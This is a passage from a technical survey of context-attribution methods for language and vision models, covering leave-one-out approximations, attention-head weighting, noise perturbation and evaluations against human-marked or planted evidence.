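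For example, take a text with 40 sentences in ten equal paragraphs. Exact leave-one-out runs the model 40 times on 39 sentences, processing 1,560 sentences in total. Deleting each paragraph in turn takes ten runs on 36 sentences. Keeping the two best paragraphs and testing their eight sentences takes eight more runs on seven sentences. The total is 416 sentences, 3.75 times fewer. Using a model with 1 billion parameters instead of 70 billion reduces compute by another factor of about 70, so the combined reduction is about 260-fold, even without caching.

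The full combination ran more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out and still recovered the large model's scores better than earlier methods. It took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the response, so exact leave-one-out takes roughly ten times as long as generating the response.

The 0.94 and 0.88 are Pearson correlations, which a few very large scores can dominate, so the 85% is better evidence that the small model finds the right sentences. Mistral 7B, which is from another model family, also works in place of a small Llama or Qwen model, but with somewhat lower accuracy.

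The comparison is less fair to ContextCite. Liu and colleagues describe it as an approximation of leave-one-out, but it predicts the effects of deleting many sentences at once. The two methods score duplicated evidence differently, and this difference lowers ContextCite's mAP as if it were an error. A low mAP therefore shows that ContextCite is an inefficient way to obtain leave-one-out scores, not that it finds the wrong evidence.

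HotpotQA also includes sentences that people marked as evidence. Measured against these, the fastest version of AttriBoT had an mAP only 10% below exact leave-one-out. The approximations lost less accuracy on this test than they did when recovering the large model's own scores. One explanation is that large and small models both respond to the evidence sentences, and a small model mainly misses responses specific to the large one. If so, the approximations are good enough for finding support for an answer but less reliable for diagnosing an unusual error in the large model.

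The results for attention again varied by model. On HotpotQA, its mAP was about 10 points higher with Qwen 72B than with Llama 70B. For Qwen, attention was the only competing method that AttriBoT did not outperform with a similar amount of compute.

### Learning one coefficient per attention head

An average over all attention heads mixes heads that do very different things. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the shortest field goal in an American football match. In Phi-3.5-mini, a head in layer 19 put high weights on the three distances that the answer mentioned, while two heads in other layers attended to apparently unrelated words. An invented example with two heads and two sentences of the bridge passage shows how the average can go wrong:

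| | Attention to sentence 1 (location) | Attention to sentence 3 (birthplace) |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Head B | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Plain average | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 × head A + 0.1 × head B | 0.16 | 0.55 |

The plain average ranks the location of the bridge above the birthplace. Giving head A nine times as much weight as head B corrects the order. AT2 (short for "Attribution with Attention") learns such coefficients from ablations. Each head has one coefficient, which stays the same for every question. The training works as follows:

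1. The model generates responses to 2,000 prompts. For each response, one records the attention that each head gives to each token of the supplied text, averaged over the tokens of a response sentence.
2. For each prompt, one removes random halves of the text 32 times and records the log-odds of that sentence.
3. The score of a source is its attention from each head, multiplied by the head's coefficient and added up over all heads:

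score(s) = Σₕ θₕ × attentionₕ(s)

4. The sum of the scores of the remaining sources is the predicted effect of an ablation. An optimizer adjusts the coefficients θ until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the recorded log-odds.

AT2 starts training with equal coefficients for all attention heads, which is the same as averaging their attention, so any improvement over that average comes from learning how to weight the heads. Because the coefficients can be negative, AT2 can also give a negative score to a sentence that makes the answer less likely.

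Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with 400 examples each from HotpotQA, the news summaries, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. The last two consist of real search queries, which the model answers from a Wikipedia article in Natural Questions and from web page passages in MS MARCO. They measured the top-5 drop and the LDS with both tokens and sentences as sources. AT2 beat average attention and the gradient norm throughout. It performed about as well as a ContextCite-style surrogate that used many ablations for each response, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly.

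Two further results suggest that the coefficients describe the model more than the training data. AT2 did about as well when trained on general instructions with supporting texts as when trained on the dataset used for the test. The coefficients also worked for whole sentences, although the training used single tokens as sources.

The method also worked on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The questions came from DROP and opinion surveys, and the sources included the model's own reasoning. A high score for a reasoning step does not show which document led to that step.

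In a more practical test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues shortened the prompt to the passages that an attribution method ranked highest and generated a new answer from those. They used HotpotQA, where each question comes with two relevant passages among many irrelevant ones, and models answer much better when they receive only the relevant two. On 4,000 questions, selecting passages with AT2 improved the answers more than selecting them with average attention or with a surrogate fitted to 32 ablations. The result doesn't depend on removal scores, which AT2's training resembles. However, AT2 had an advantage because it was trained on data from HotpotQA and the other two methods were not.

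AT2 has two limits that no choice of coefficients can remove. It adds up the contributions of separate tokens, so it cannot represent two sentences that matter only together. Attention is also not specific to the answer the model gives, so an attribution for "Bern" can include a sentence that supports "Zurich".

### Attribution from a single head

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* goes further with AttnAttrib, a method that uses only one attention head. It is for questions whose answer the model copies from the text. To find a suitable head, the researchers wrote passages that give false answers to 1,000 factual questions, such as a text that places Seattle's Space Needle in New York. A model that answers "New York" must have taken that answer from the passage.

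They then ran the model on an unrelated text, copied the output of one head from that run into the original run, and recorded how far the probability of "New York" fell. A large fall means that the head directly affects the answer. Replacing about ten heads together reduced the probability of the answer to less than 0.05. Among the influential heads, they looked for one that focused its attention on a few words of the passage. In Vicuna-7B, an early chat model based on Llama, this was head 30 in layer 18. Repeating the search on Llama-3-8B with only 200 questions produced nearly the same list of influential heads.

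For each answer token, AttnAttrib finds the word in the passage that receives the most attention from this head and returns the sentence containing it. The researchers tested it on Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, using data that included Natural Questions and HotpotQA questions that require at most one step of reasoning, and compared its output with the evidence marked in each dataset. AttnAttrib did better than gradient-based attribution, sentence similarity and two ways of asking the model for its source. On HotpotQA, it was about 20% better by F1, which combines the share of returned text that is correct with the share of correct text that is returned.

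These tests measure plausibility. For long answers, the researchers also deleted the selected sentences, which changed the probability of the response more than deleting the sentences selected by the other methods. The results show that one well-chosen head can beat asking the model, but the comparison did not include average attention, so they don't show how much is gained by choosing a head instead of averaging.

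Questions that require several steps were harder:

| Steps needed | Vicuna-7B, F1 | Llama-3-8B, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

The groups differ in size, particularly above two steps, so the small differences between two, three and four steps may not mean anything. For comparison questions with yes-or-no answers, the F1 was only 0.14, but it rose to 0.48 when the prompt asked the model to include supporting words from the text in its answer. The head finds where the model copies a word from, and "yes" usually isn't copied from the text. In the bridge example, the head should find "Bern" in sentence 3 but might well miss sentence 2, which the model needs for the designer's name but doesn't copy.

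The head's attention can also mislead when the model answers from memory. In a second set of passages, the researchers replaced the answer with a dash, so the model had to recall it, but the head still attended strongly to the dash. Its attention therefore shows where the answer is, or should be, in the text, but does not show that the model took the answer from there.

### Noise instead of deletion

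*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to token embeddings instead of deleting tokens. It increases the noise on each token separately until the model's prediction changes, and takes the smallest amount that any token required. It then adds this amount to each token in turn and scores the token by how much the answer's probability falls. This is meant to keep the altered input close to text that the model can handle.

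The Noiser paper compared Noiser with nine other methods on six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. It added each method's soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness, divided the sum by the result for random scores, and took the logarithm, so zero means no better than random. The table shows averages over the six models for seven of the ten methods. Occlusion, which covers up parts of the input in turn, is related to leave-one-out.

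| Method | Factual statements | Word pairs | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Attention rollout | −0.03 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

Noiser leads by a wide margin, but the test resembles the method because both disturb the token embeddings. The measures also lack Huang and Chan's later correction for how much text a method keeps. For word pairs, eight of the ten methods have the same results to four decimal places for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, which suggests a copying error.

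More importantly, none of the three tasks involves answering a question from a document. The models complete statements such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", finish a sentence with a related word, or continue a short biography. Attention performs poorly on these tasks, as it does on document tasks, but the tests used last-layer attention and rollout rather than an average over all heads. It is not yet known whether Noiser would beat ContextCite or AT2 on supplied documents.

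### Costs per answer

For a HotpotQA prompt with 41 sentences and about 1,250 tokens, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Computation for each answer | Preparation for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | Almost none beyond generating the answer | None |
| AttnAttrib | Almost none beyond generating the answer | Search for a suitable head |
| AT2 | Less than half a forward pass | About 64,000 forward passes |
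| Gradient norm | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | None |
| ContextCite | 32 forward passes, each on about half the text | None |
| Leave-one-out | 42 forward passes | None |
| AttriBoT, fastest version | About 1/300 of leave-one-out | A smaller model of the same family |
| Noiser | At least 12,500 forward passes | None |

The amount of computation ContextCite saves over leave-one-out depends on the length of the text. Its 32 runs process about as much text as 16 runs on the whole prompt, so on HotpotQA it needs somewhat less than half the computation of leave-one-out. On TyDi QA, with 166 sentences, it needs about a tenth. Both methods can explain several statements in the same response without further runs. Noiser's computation goes into searching for the right amount of noise, which takes ten runs for each token.

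Training AT2 takes as much compute as applying ContextCite with 32 ablations to 2,000 responses. AT2 therefore requires less compute for a service that explains thousands of answers from the same model, while ContextCite requires less for someone who wants to check a few answers. Much current software does not store attention weights during generation because this would take too much memory, so the time measured for AT2 includes recomputing them. AT2 still took less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass on Llama-3.1-8B.

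### When attention is a strong baseline

Average attention has come close to ContextCite on one 8-billion-parameter Llama model but failed on two versions of Phi. The difference may depend on where the useful heads are. In Phi-3.5-mini, the heads with large AT2 coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B they were spread more evenly over the network. If the useful heads all lie in a few layers, averaging over every layer dilutes their attention with that of heads that have little to do with the answer. Two models are too few to establish this, but averaging over the middle layers alone would be an easy test.

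Model size does not seem to predict whether attention works, since attention did noticeably better on Qwen 72B than on the similarly large Llama 70B. A new method that beats average attention on a single model may therefore have beaten a weak baseline. AT2 is the stronger comparison because it starts from the same attention weights and differs only in how it combines them. If a gradient or perturbation method can't beat AT2 at predicting the effect of deletions, its extra computation for each answer gives it no advantage on that test.

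A single attention head is a strong baseline only when the model copies its answer word for word, and finding that head requires a search on each model. Combining many heads with learned coefficients is a better choice for yes-or-no answers and answers that draw on several facts, but this method still treats each sentence's contribution as separate.

Users can also check the attribution for an individual answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few ablations out when fitting ContextCite and measuring how well the scores predict the effects of those ablations. Users can run the same check on attention by deleting random sets of sentences a dozen or so times, adding up the attention scores of the remaining sentences each time, and seeing whether the sums rise and fall with the probability of the answer.

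## Comparison with evidence marked by people

Many datasets record which words, sentences or image regions people regard as the evidence for an answer. Checking how well an attribution recovers this evidence does not require altering the input or rerunning the model. The result measures plausibility, and it bears on faithfulness only if the model relied on the same evidence as people.

### How people mark evidence

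Annotators usually mark what supports the correct answer. In CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions, workers highlighted the words that justify the correct option, according to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022). If a model picks a different option, the highlights support an answer the model didn't give.

In HotpotQA, the marked evidence consists of whole sentences. *RoPE-LIME* (2026), which introduces a perturbation method, uses these sentences as ground truth for 989 questions. MultiRC, one of the datasets in ERASER (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), also has marked evidence, for questions that require several sentences of a passage. All proposed answers to a question share the same evidence, so it can't be used to distinguish what made the model accept one answer from what made it reject another.

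For images, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed workers a blurred picture with a question and its correct answer. The workers sharpened as few regions as possible while still letting someone else answer the question. Other people then answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened pictures, compared with 80.0% from the originals. In a version that hid the answer, workers often stopped sharpening too early on counting questions, for instance after finding two of three players. The dataset, VQA-HAT, covers about 60,000 question-image pairs.

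People don't all mark the same evidence, which limits how well any attribution can match their markings. On 99 MultiRC passages, different people's markings matched with an F1 of 0.75. For images, the VQA-HAT maps that Das and colleagues collected from different people for the same question had an average rank correlation of 0.62. Eye tracking can give much lower values. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), which did not involve question answering, the correlation between two people was only 0.25 or 0.27, depending on the task. A model with a correlation of 0.25 would therefore match people about as well as they match each other in the eye-tracking study, but much less well on VQA-HAT.

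### Measuring the match

Suppose ten people mark the evidence in the bridge passage, and an attribution method scores the same sentences:

| Sentence | People who marked it | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (location) | 2 | 0.15 |
| 2 (designer) | 8 | 0.10 |
| 3 (birthplace) | 10 | 0.50 |
| 4 (studies in Zurich) | 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 (opening) | 0 | 0.05 |

A sentence counts as evidence if more than half of the people marked it, so sentences 2 and 3 are evidence. The attribution method selects its top three sentences, which are 3, 4 and 1. Precision is the share of selected sentences that are evidence, here 1/3. Recall is the share of the evidence that the method selected, here 1/2.

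Average precision does not require choosing a k. In this example it is (1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75, which is only 0.16 above the 0.59 that a random ranking of these five sentences would average. AttriBoT also uses average precision in its evaluation, and ERASER uses a similar measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

Rank correlation uses the full human map instead of a yes-or-no label. The people's counts rank the sentences 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, and the attribution ranks them 3, 4, 1, 2, 5. Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.60.

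### Early results on reading comprehension

Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*, compared Integrated Gradients with human evidence on 500 questions from SQuAD. Two annotators marked the passage words they considered most important, with instructions not to mark only the answer, and then settled their differences. To extract the model's evidence, the researchers removed words in order of their Integrated Gradients scores until the model's answer changed. The removed words counted as its evidence. The other columns compare these words with the human evidence, with and without the words of the answer:

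| Model | Share of passage removed | Precision | Recall | Precision without answer | Recall without answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7% | 95% | 17% | 23% | 5% |
| BiDAF | 16% | 86% | 20% | 29% | 9% |
| QANet | 17% | 83% | 20% | 28% | 8% |
| DCN | 22% | 65% | 27% | 23% | 14% |

Precision was high mainly because both sets of words contained the answer. Leaving the answer out lowers precision by 42 to 72 percentage points, although the paper's text reports a drop of only 10–20%.

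The low recall partly reflects the stopping rule. These models can answer only with words from the passage, so removing the answer itself is usually enough to change the prediction. For the question "What was Maria Curie the first female recipient of?", people marked seven content words, including the answer, "Nobel Prize". The method extracted only those two words for BERT, which gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/7. The procedure removed the most text for DCN, which had the highest recall. Ramnath and colleagues did not test attention, leave-one-out or random words, so their figures don't show whether another method would have come closer to the words people marked.

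ERASER does include such comparisons. On MultiRC, DeYoung and colleagues applied attention, gradients and LIME to the same BERT-based model and measured both agreement with people and the effect of removing words:

| Method | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradient | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
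| Random scores | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

The three methods rank in opposite orders on agreement with people and on comprehensiveness. Attention matched the human evidence best, but removing its top words had little more effect than removing random ones. A better match with people therefore need not mean a larger effect on the model. The table doesn't prove that LIME is the most faithful method, because LIME learns from removals and so has an advantage on comprehensiveness.

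Attention's lead does not hold on two other ERASER datasets, one for fact-checking and one for judging whether one sentence follows from another. LIME matched the evidence people marked more closely on both. On the second dataset, Kamp and colleagues found that perturbation methods agreed with people better than gradient methods did. They note that earlier studies had reached contradictory conclusions about which of the two agrees better.

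ERASER reports two high AUPRC figures for attention that are probably artefacts. Attention had an AUPRC of 0.525 on BoolQ and 0.506 on a set of medical articles, while random scores had 0.074 and 0.014. If all tokens have the same score, a common way of calculating the area gives (1 + s)/2, where s is the share of tokens that people marked. Random scores have an AUPRC of about s, so the formula gives about 0.507 for the medical articles, close to the figure for attention. The attention weights on these long documents may therefore have been almost uniform, which would also explain why removing the tokens with the highest weights had almost no effect.

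### Human and model attention on images

Das and colleagues compared their human maps with the attention of two models that answered questions about images. They reduced each map to a grid of 14 × 14 cells and calculated the rank correlation. Because people often uncovered the middle of the picture, they repeated the comparison using only human maps that did not correlate positively with a central spot:

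| Map compared with the human map | All maps | Maps without centre bias |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, question level | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Predicted gaze without a question | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Central spot | 0.46 | not reported |
| Another person's map | 0.62 | not reported |

A spot in the middle of every picture matched the regions people marked far better than either model's attention did. The restricted comparison rules out a preference for the centre as the explanation for a match, and there the models' attention did better than the predicted gaze. But the way cases were selected for this comparison penalizes any map that favours the centre, and the remaining correlations between the models' attention and the marked regions are very small.

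Two studies from 2025 used the same human maps to test newer models. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, compared several methods on Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 32 billion parameters. GLIMPSE, Shen's own method, multiplies attention by its gradient and gives later layers more weight. The last two columns show the model's average confidence in its original answer, rescaled so that 1 is its confidence with the full image, as Shen removed the top 30% of the image or restored it to a blurred copy:

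| Map | Correlation with people | Removal (lower is better) | Restoration (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM (gradient method) | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Attention with gradients, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human map | not applicable | 0.589 | 0.502 |

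Here, unlike on MultiRC, the methods that matched people best also did best in the removal test. The human maps did even better, which is independent evidence that the model generally depends on the regions people uncovered. Agreement with people is therefore more informative about faithfulness here.

The correlation of 0.25 is still modest, and it is below the 0.46 that Das and colleagues found for a central spot. The two figures are not strictly comparable, though, because Shen averaged several people's maps for each question. Shen reports the settings that gave GLIMPSE its best results. Without the extra weight on later layers, its correlation fell to −0.17.

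Shen's comparison has no perturbation baseline, but *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) tested a perturbation method on two LLaVA models. The method searches for a small image region whose removal lowers the answer's probability and whose restoration raises it. It did better than gradient and attention-based methods in removal tests on other datasets, but its correlation with the human maps was about −0.20 for both models.

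Shen suggests that the search favours scattered pixels over whole objects. That could explain a correlation near zero, but it doesn't clearly explain a negative one. The two studies used different models and possibly different questions, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the attribution method.

Even when a model relies, on average, on the evidence people mark, it may use something else for a particular question. When people were asked what type of tennis court a picture showed, they uncovered the player. GLIMPSE highlighted the clay surface and the lines, and the model correctly answered that it was a clay court. The human map is a poor reference here because the surface is better evidence than the player.

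### Recent comparisons on text

*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a variant of leave-one-out on HotpotQA, TyDi QA and MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. The variant scores a sentence by how much removing it changes the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position of the response. On four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the variant's top-scoring sentence was one that people had marked as evidence more often than the top sentences of ContextCite and two other methods were. The average improvement was about 10.7%. The paper did not include attention weights as a baseline.

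Checking only the top-scoring sentence is a lenient test for questions that need several sentences to answer. One MuSiQue question asks for the birth date of the person who was part of the Swedish pop group Ratata. The sentence giving Mauro Scocco's birth date scored 18.64, while the sentence naming him as the group's singer scored 0.11. The attribution passes the test without identifying the link between the group and the person. The low score may still be accurate, because another sentence also connects Scocco with Ratata and remains when the sentence naming him as singer is removed.

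*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) includes both attention and perturbation methods in its comparison, but the results are hard to interpret. The test placed an unrelated story before a science passage and asked a question about the science. Each method's score was the share of its attribution on marked words in the science passage minus the share on the story. On four language models, attention rollout scored −0.39 to −0.52, Integrated Gradients −0.28 to −0.41 and ContextCite −0.09 to −0.18. The replacement method ReAGent scored 3.35 to 3.78, and HETA scored 4.25 to 5.10.

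The paper defines its score as the difference between two shares of the same total, which can't exceed 1, so the highest scores must involve an error or an unstated change of scale. The story always comes first, which puts attention rollout at a disadvantage because it favours early tokens. The paper's results table also describes the marked words as human-annotated, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked them. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which method agrees best with people.

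### When the model uses a shortcut

Suppose the bridge question comes with the options "Bern", "Zurich" and "Geneva", and a model has learned to pick the shortest one. It answers "Bern" without using the passage. People mark eight content words: "Robert Maillart designed", "Salginatobel Bridge", "Maillart", "born" and "Bern".

A faithful attribution for this model gives all the weight to the options and none to the passage. Its precision and recall against the human evidence are both 0. Another method highlights the content words in the sentence that contains the answer: "Maillart", "born", "Bern" and "1872". Three of the four are in the human evidence, so its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/8. It would highlight the same words for any model that answered "Bern", however the model reached that answer.

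The second attribution is still more useful to a reader who wants to check the answer, because it points to the sentence that states the birthplace. Agreement with evidence marked by people is a sensible measure for this reader, but it would favour the wrong method for a developer who needs to know that the model ignores the passage.

Before using human evidence to test faithfulness, an evaluator needs to show that the model depends on that evidence. One way is to delete the marked sentences and keep only the questions where this makes the answer improbable. This would exclude the shortest-option model, but not a model that finds "Bern" by matching "born in" without working out who designed the bridge, because deleting sentences 2 and 3 together also removes the text that this model needs.

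Deleting the marked sentences one at a time would reveal that difference, but it could also make duplicated evidence look irrelevant. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that human evidence tends to be redundant in tasks that classify a single text, whereas its parts tend to depend on each other in tasks that combine a document with a query. Single deletions should therefore work better for question answering than for tasks such as classifying film reviews, though they would still be unreliable when retrieved documents repeat a fact.

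## Experiments where the right attribution is known

Human-annotated evidence can test whether an attribution method is faithful only if the model relies on that evidence. An experimenter who controls the training data can make the correct answer depend on a known part of the input, train a model, confirm that it learned this dependence, and then check whether the attribution method identifies that part.

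An experimenter can take a set of yes/no questions about passages, replace each correct answer with the result of a coin toss, and add the word "moreover" to the passage whenever the result is "yes". Nothing else in the question or passage then helps predict the answer. If a model trained on these examples gets 98% of new ones right, it must be using "moreover". An attribution for that model is then wrong if it explains a "yes" by highlighting other words.

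### Planting a feature

Zhou and colleagues, who gave the example of the time-stamped X-rays, turned this idea into a general procedure. They begin by weakening the features already in the data. Each example keeps its original label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one. A model that uses only the original features can then expect an accuracy of at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

which is 80% for r = 0.8 and no better than guessing for r = 0.5. They then add a feature, such as a watermark, that depends on the new label. Any model with an expected accuracy above p* must be using the added feature. A small test set leaves some room for luck, but not much. With r = 0.5 and 200 test images, a model that ignores the watermark will get 120 or more right about 0.3% of the time, and 190 practically never.

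A model can also use the absence of a feature. If only one class has a watermark in the corner, an empty corner is evidence for the other class. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat every place where a change could have occurred as the correct region, for both classes. They measure the share of the attribution that falls there:

share = Σ |sᵢ| over the region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole input

When r = 0.5 and the model is almost always right, this share should be close to 1.

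Researchers trained 100 image classifiers to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, using random labels and one of five image alterations: blurring, a brightness change, a hue shift, pixel noise or a watermark. In 70% of the runs, accuracy exceeded 95%. For these classifiers, none of the five attribution methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently assigned close to 100% of the attribution to the altered region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the altered region covered 40% of the image. A random map would score 40%, so SHAP's average was about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

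The methods often found a watermark when it was present but missed the empty corner when its absence led to the opposite answer. A perturbation method such as LIME can hide a watermark but cannot easily add one. The "moreover" example has the same problem, because a "no" answer depends on a missing word, which the method cannot delete.

Zhou and colleagues also worked out how much credit a planted feature deserves when the original features still help. They divide up the classifier's accuracy by Shapley values. Accuracy is 0.5 with neither kind of feature, about 1 with the planted feature (alone or with the others), and at most r with the original features alone. The planted feature's value is then at least

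½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)]

out of a total of 0.5, which is a share of at least 1.5 − r. At r = 0.8 it should get at least 70% of the credit. For watermarks, SHAP's share fell as r rose, as one would expect. For the other alterations it did not, even though SHAP approximates Shapley values. Part of the mismatch may arise because SHAP divides up a single prediction, whereas this bound divides up accuracy over a whole dataset.

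### Attention and rationales on planted words

For text, Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews. They then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A BiLSTM with an attention layer reached an accuracy above 97%, so it must have relied on the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their share of the attention averaged 10.3% over eleven training runs.

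In another version, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label, while the other half had a randomly chosen article throughout. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, the uninformative articles received 12.6%, and other words received 75.4%. When the informative articles were in the first half, one model attended almost only to them, which on its own would have suggested that attention works. The pattern disappeared in further runs, where the attention on these articles varied widely (an average of 15.9% with a standard deviation of 25.7 points).

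This is stronger evidence against attention than a low rank correlation, because in these experiments we know which words decided the answer. It applies to recurrent networks, which may well have picked up "the" by attending to the noun after it, but a heatmap would still highlight the wrong word.

Rationale models, in which one component selects some words and another makes the prediction from those words alone, do much better. When all articles were informative, the selected words were almost as good as the selection limit allowed, except in one setting. When half the articles were uninformative, the models still selected almost only articles, but they missed some informative ones and included uninformative ones. So even when a prediction depends only on the selected words, it may not depend on all of them.

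### Whether planted features are too easy

A watermark that perfectly predicts the label is an unusually clear cue. Natural cues are often weaker, and several may work together, so a method that finds the watermark could still miss them. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between realistic data and a known answer. This limitation casts more doubt on a passed test than on a failed one, because a method that misses an obvious cue is unlikely to be reliable on subtle ones.

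*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) includes harder planted cues. It adds examples with made-up tokens to three ordinary text datasets. In the easiest version, one token determines the label. In the "context" version, that token counts only if a certain other token is also present. In the "order" version, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. The trained models scored at least 99.7% on new texts whose labels followed the planted rule. Models trained without the added examples scored 50%, so nothing else in those texts revealed the label.

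The table shows results on long film reviews. Precision is the share of the k top-scored tokens that were planted, with k = 1 for the easiest version and k = 2 for the others.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, context | LSTM, order | BERT, one token | BERT, context | BERT, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
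| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients, symbol reference | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 ablations | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

On the LSTM, every method finds a single planted token, but none reliably finds both when two are planted. A method that always found one of the two and missed the other would have a precision of 0.5. The ranking of the methods also depends on the model. The gradient norm is by far the best method on BERT but one of the worst on the LSTM's two-token cues. Averaging the gradient's coordinates instead of taking their norm lowered precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all datasets and cues.

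Each result comes from a single trained model, so small differences mean little. The large differences show that success on a test with one planted word doesn't guarantee that a method will work for other models or other cues. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining the real model, in which one trains a model that must use a known feature of the kind one is looking for and checks which methods find it.

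With a language model, the planted feature can be text that changes the answer, inserted into the supplied documents. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to find such text. On HotpotQA, its precision and recall were 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM, a perturbation method.

### CLEVR-XAI: image questions with known relevant objects

CLEVR is a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple objects on a grey surface. A program writes the questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and works out the answers from a description of the scene, so it can also identify which object a question is about. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used this to mark the relevant objects for 39,761 simple questions, which concern one object each, and 100,000 complex ones. Each of the 10,000 images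 contains three to ten objects.

They compare the attribution map with the pixels of the relevant object in two ways:

mass accuracy = total score inside the object / total score of the image

rank accuracy = number of the K highest-scored pixels inside the object / K

where K is the number of pixels in the object. Suppose an object covers three pixels with scores of 0.50, 0.15 and 0.05, and two pixels outside it score 0.20 and 0.10. Mass accuracy is 0.70. The three highest scores are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.15, so rank accuracy is 2/3. Mass accuracy doesn't require a map to cover the whole object, which is sensible because a model may recognize a sphere from part of its outline.

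The model was a Relation Network, which combines an image network with an LSTM for the question and compares pairs of image locations. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The table gives average results for correct answers. Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet are gradient methods that block negative signals as they pass back through the network.

| Method | Mass, simple | Rank, simple | Mass, simple, large objects | Mass, complex | Mass on any object, simple |
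|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

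For the complex questions, the table uses the strictest key, which contains only objects that the question singles out as unique. LRP scores highest on every measure that requires the right object, and the methods rank similarly on simple and complex questions. All methods do better on large objects. When the model was extremely confident, LRP's mass accuracy on simple questions rose from 0.85 to 0.90.

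These figures are best cases, because Arras and colleagues tried several versions of each method and ten ways of combining the three colour channels, then reported the best result on the same benchmark. For Integrated Gradients, replacing a black reference image with the average colour raised mass accuracy from 0.27 to 0.71, probably because the grey background differs from black and so received part of the attribution. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. A user who didn't know the right attribution couldn't have made these choices. Samek, a co-author, is also one of the inventors of LRP. The comparison includes no attention weights, leave-one-out scores, LIME or SHAP, so it ranks gradient and relevance methods only against each other.

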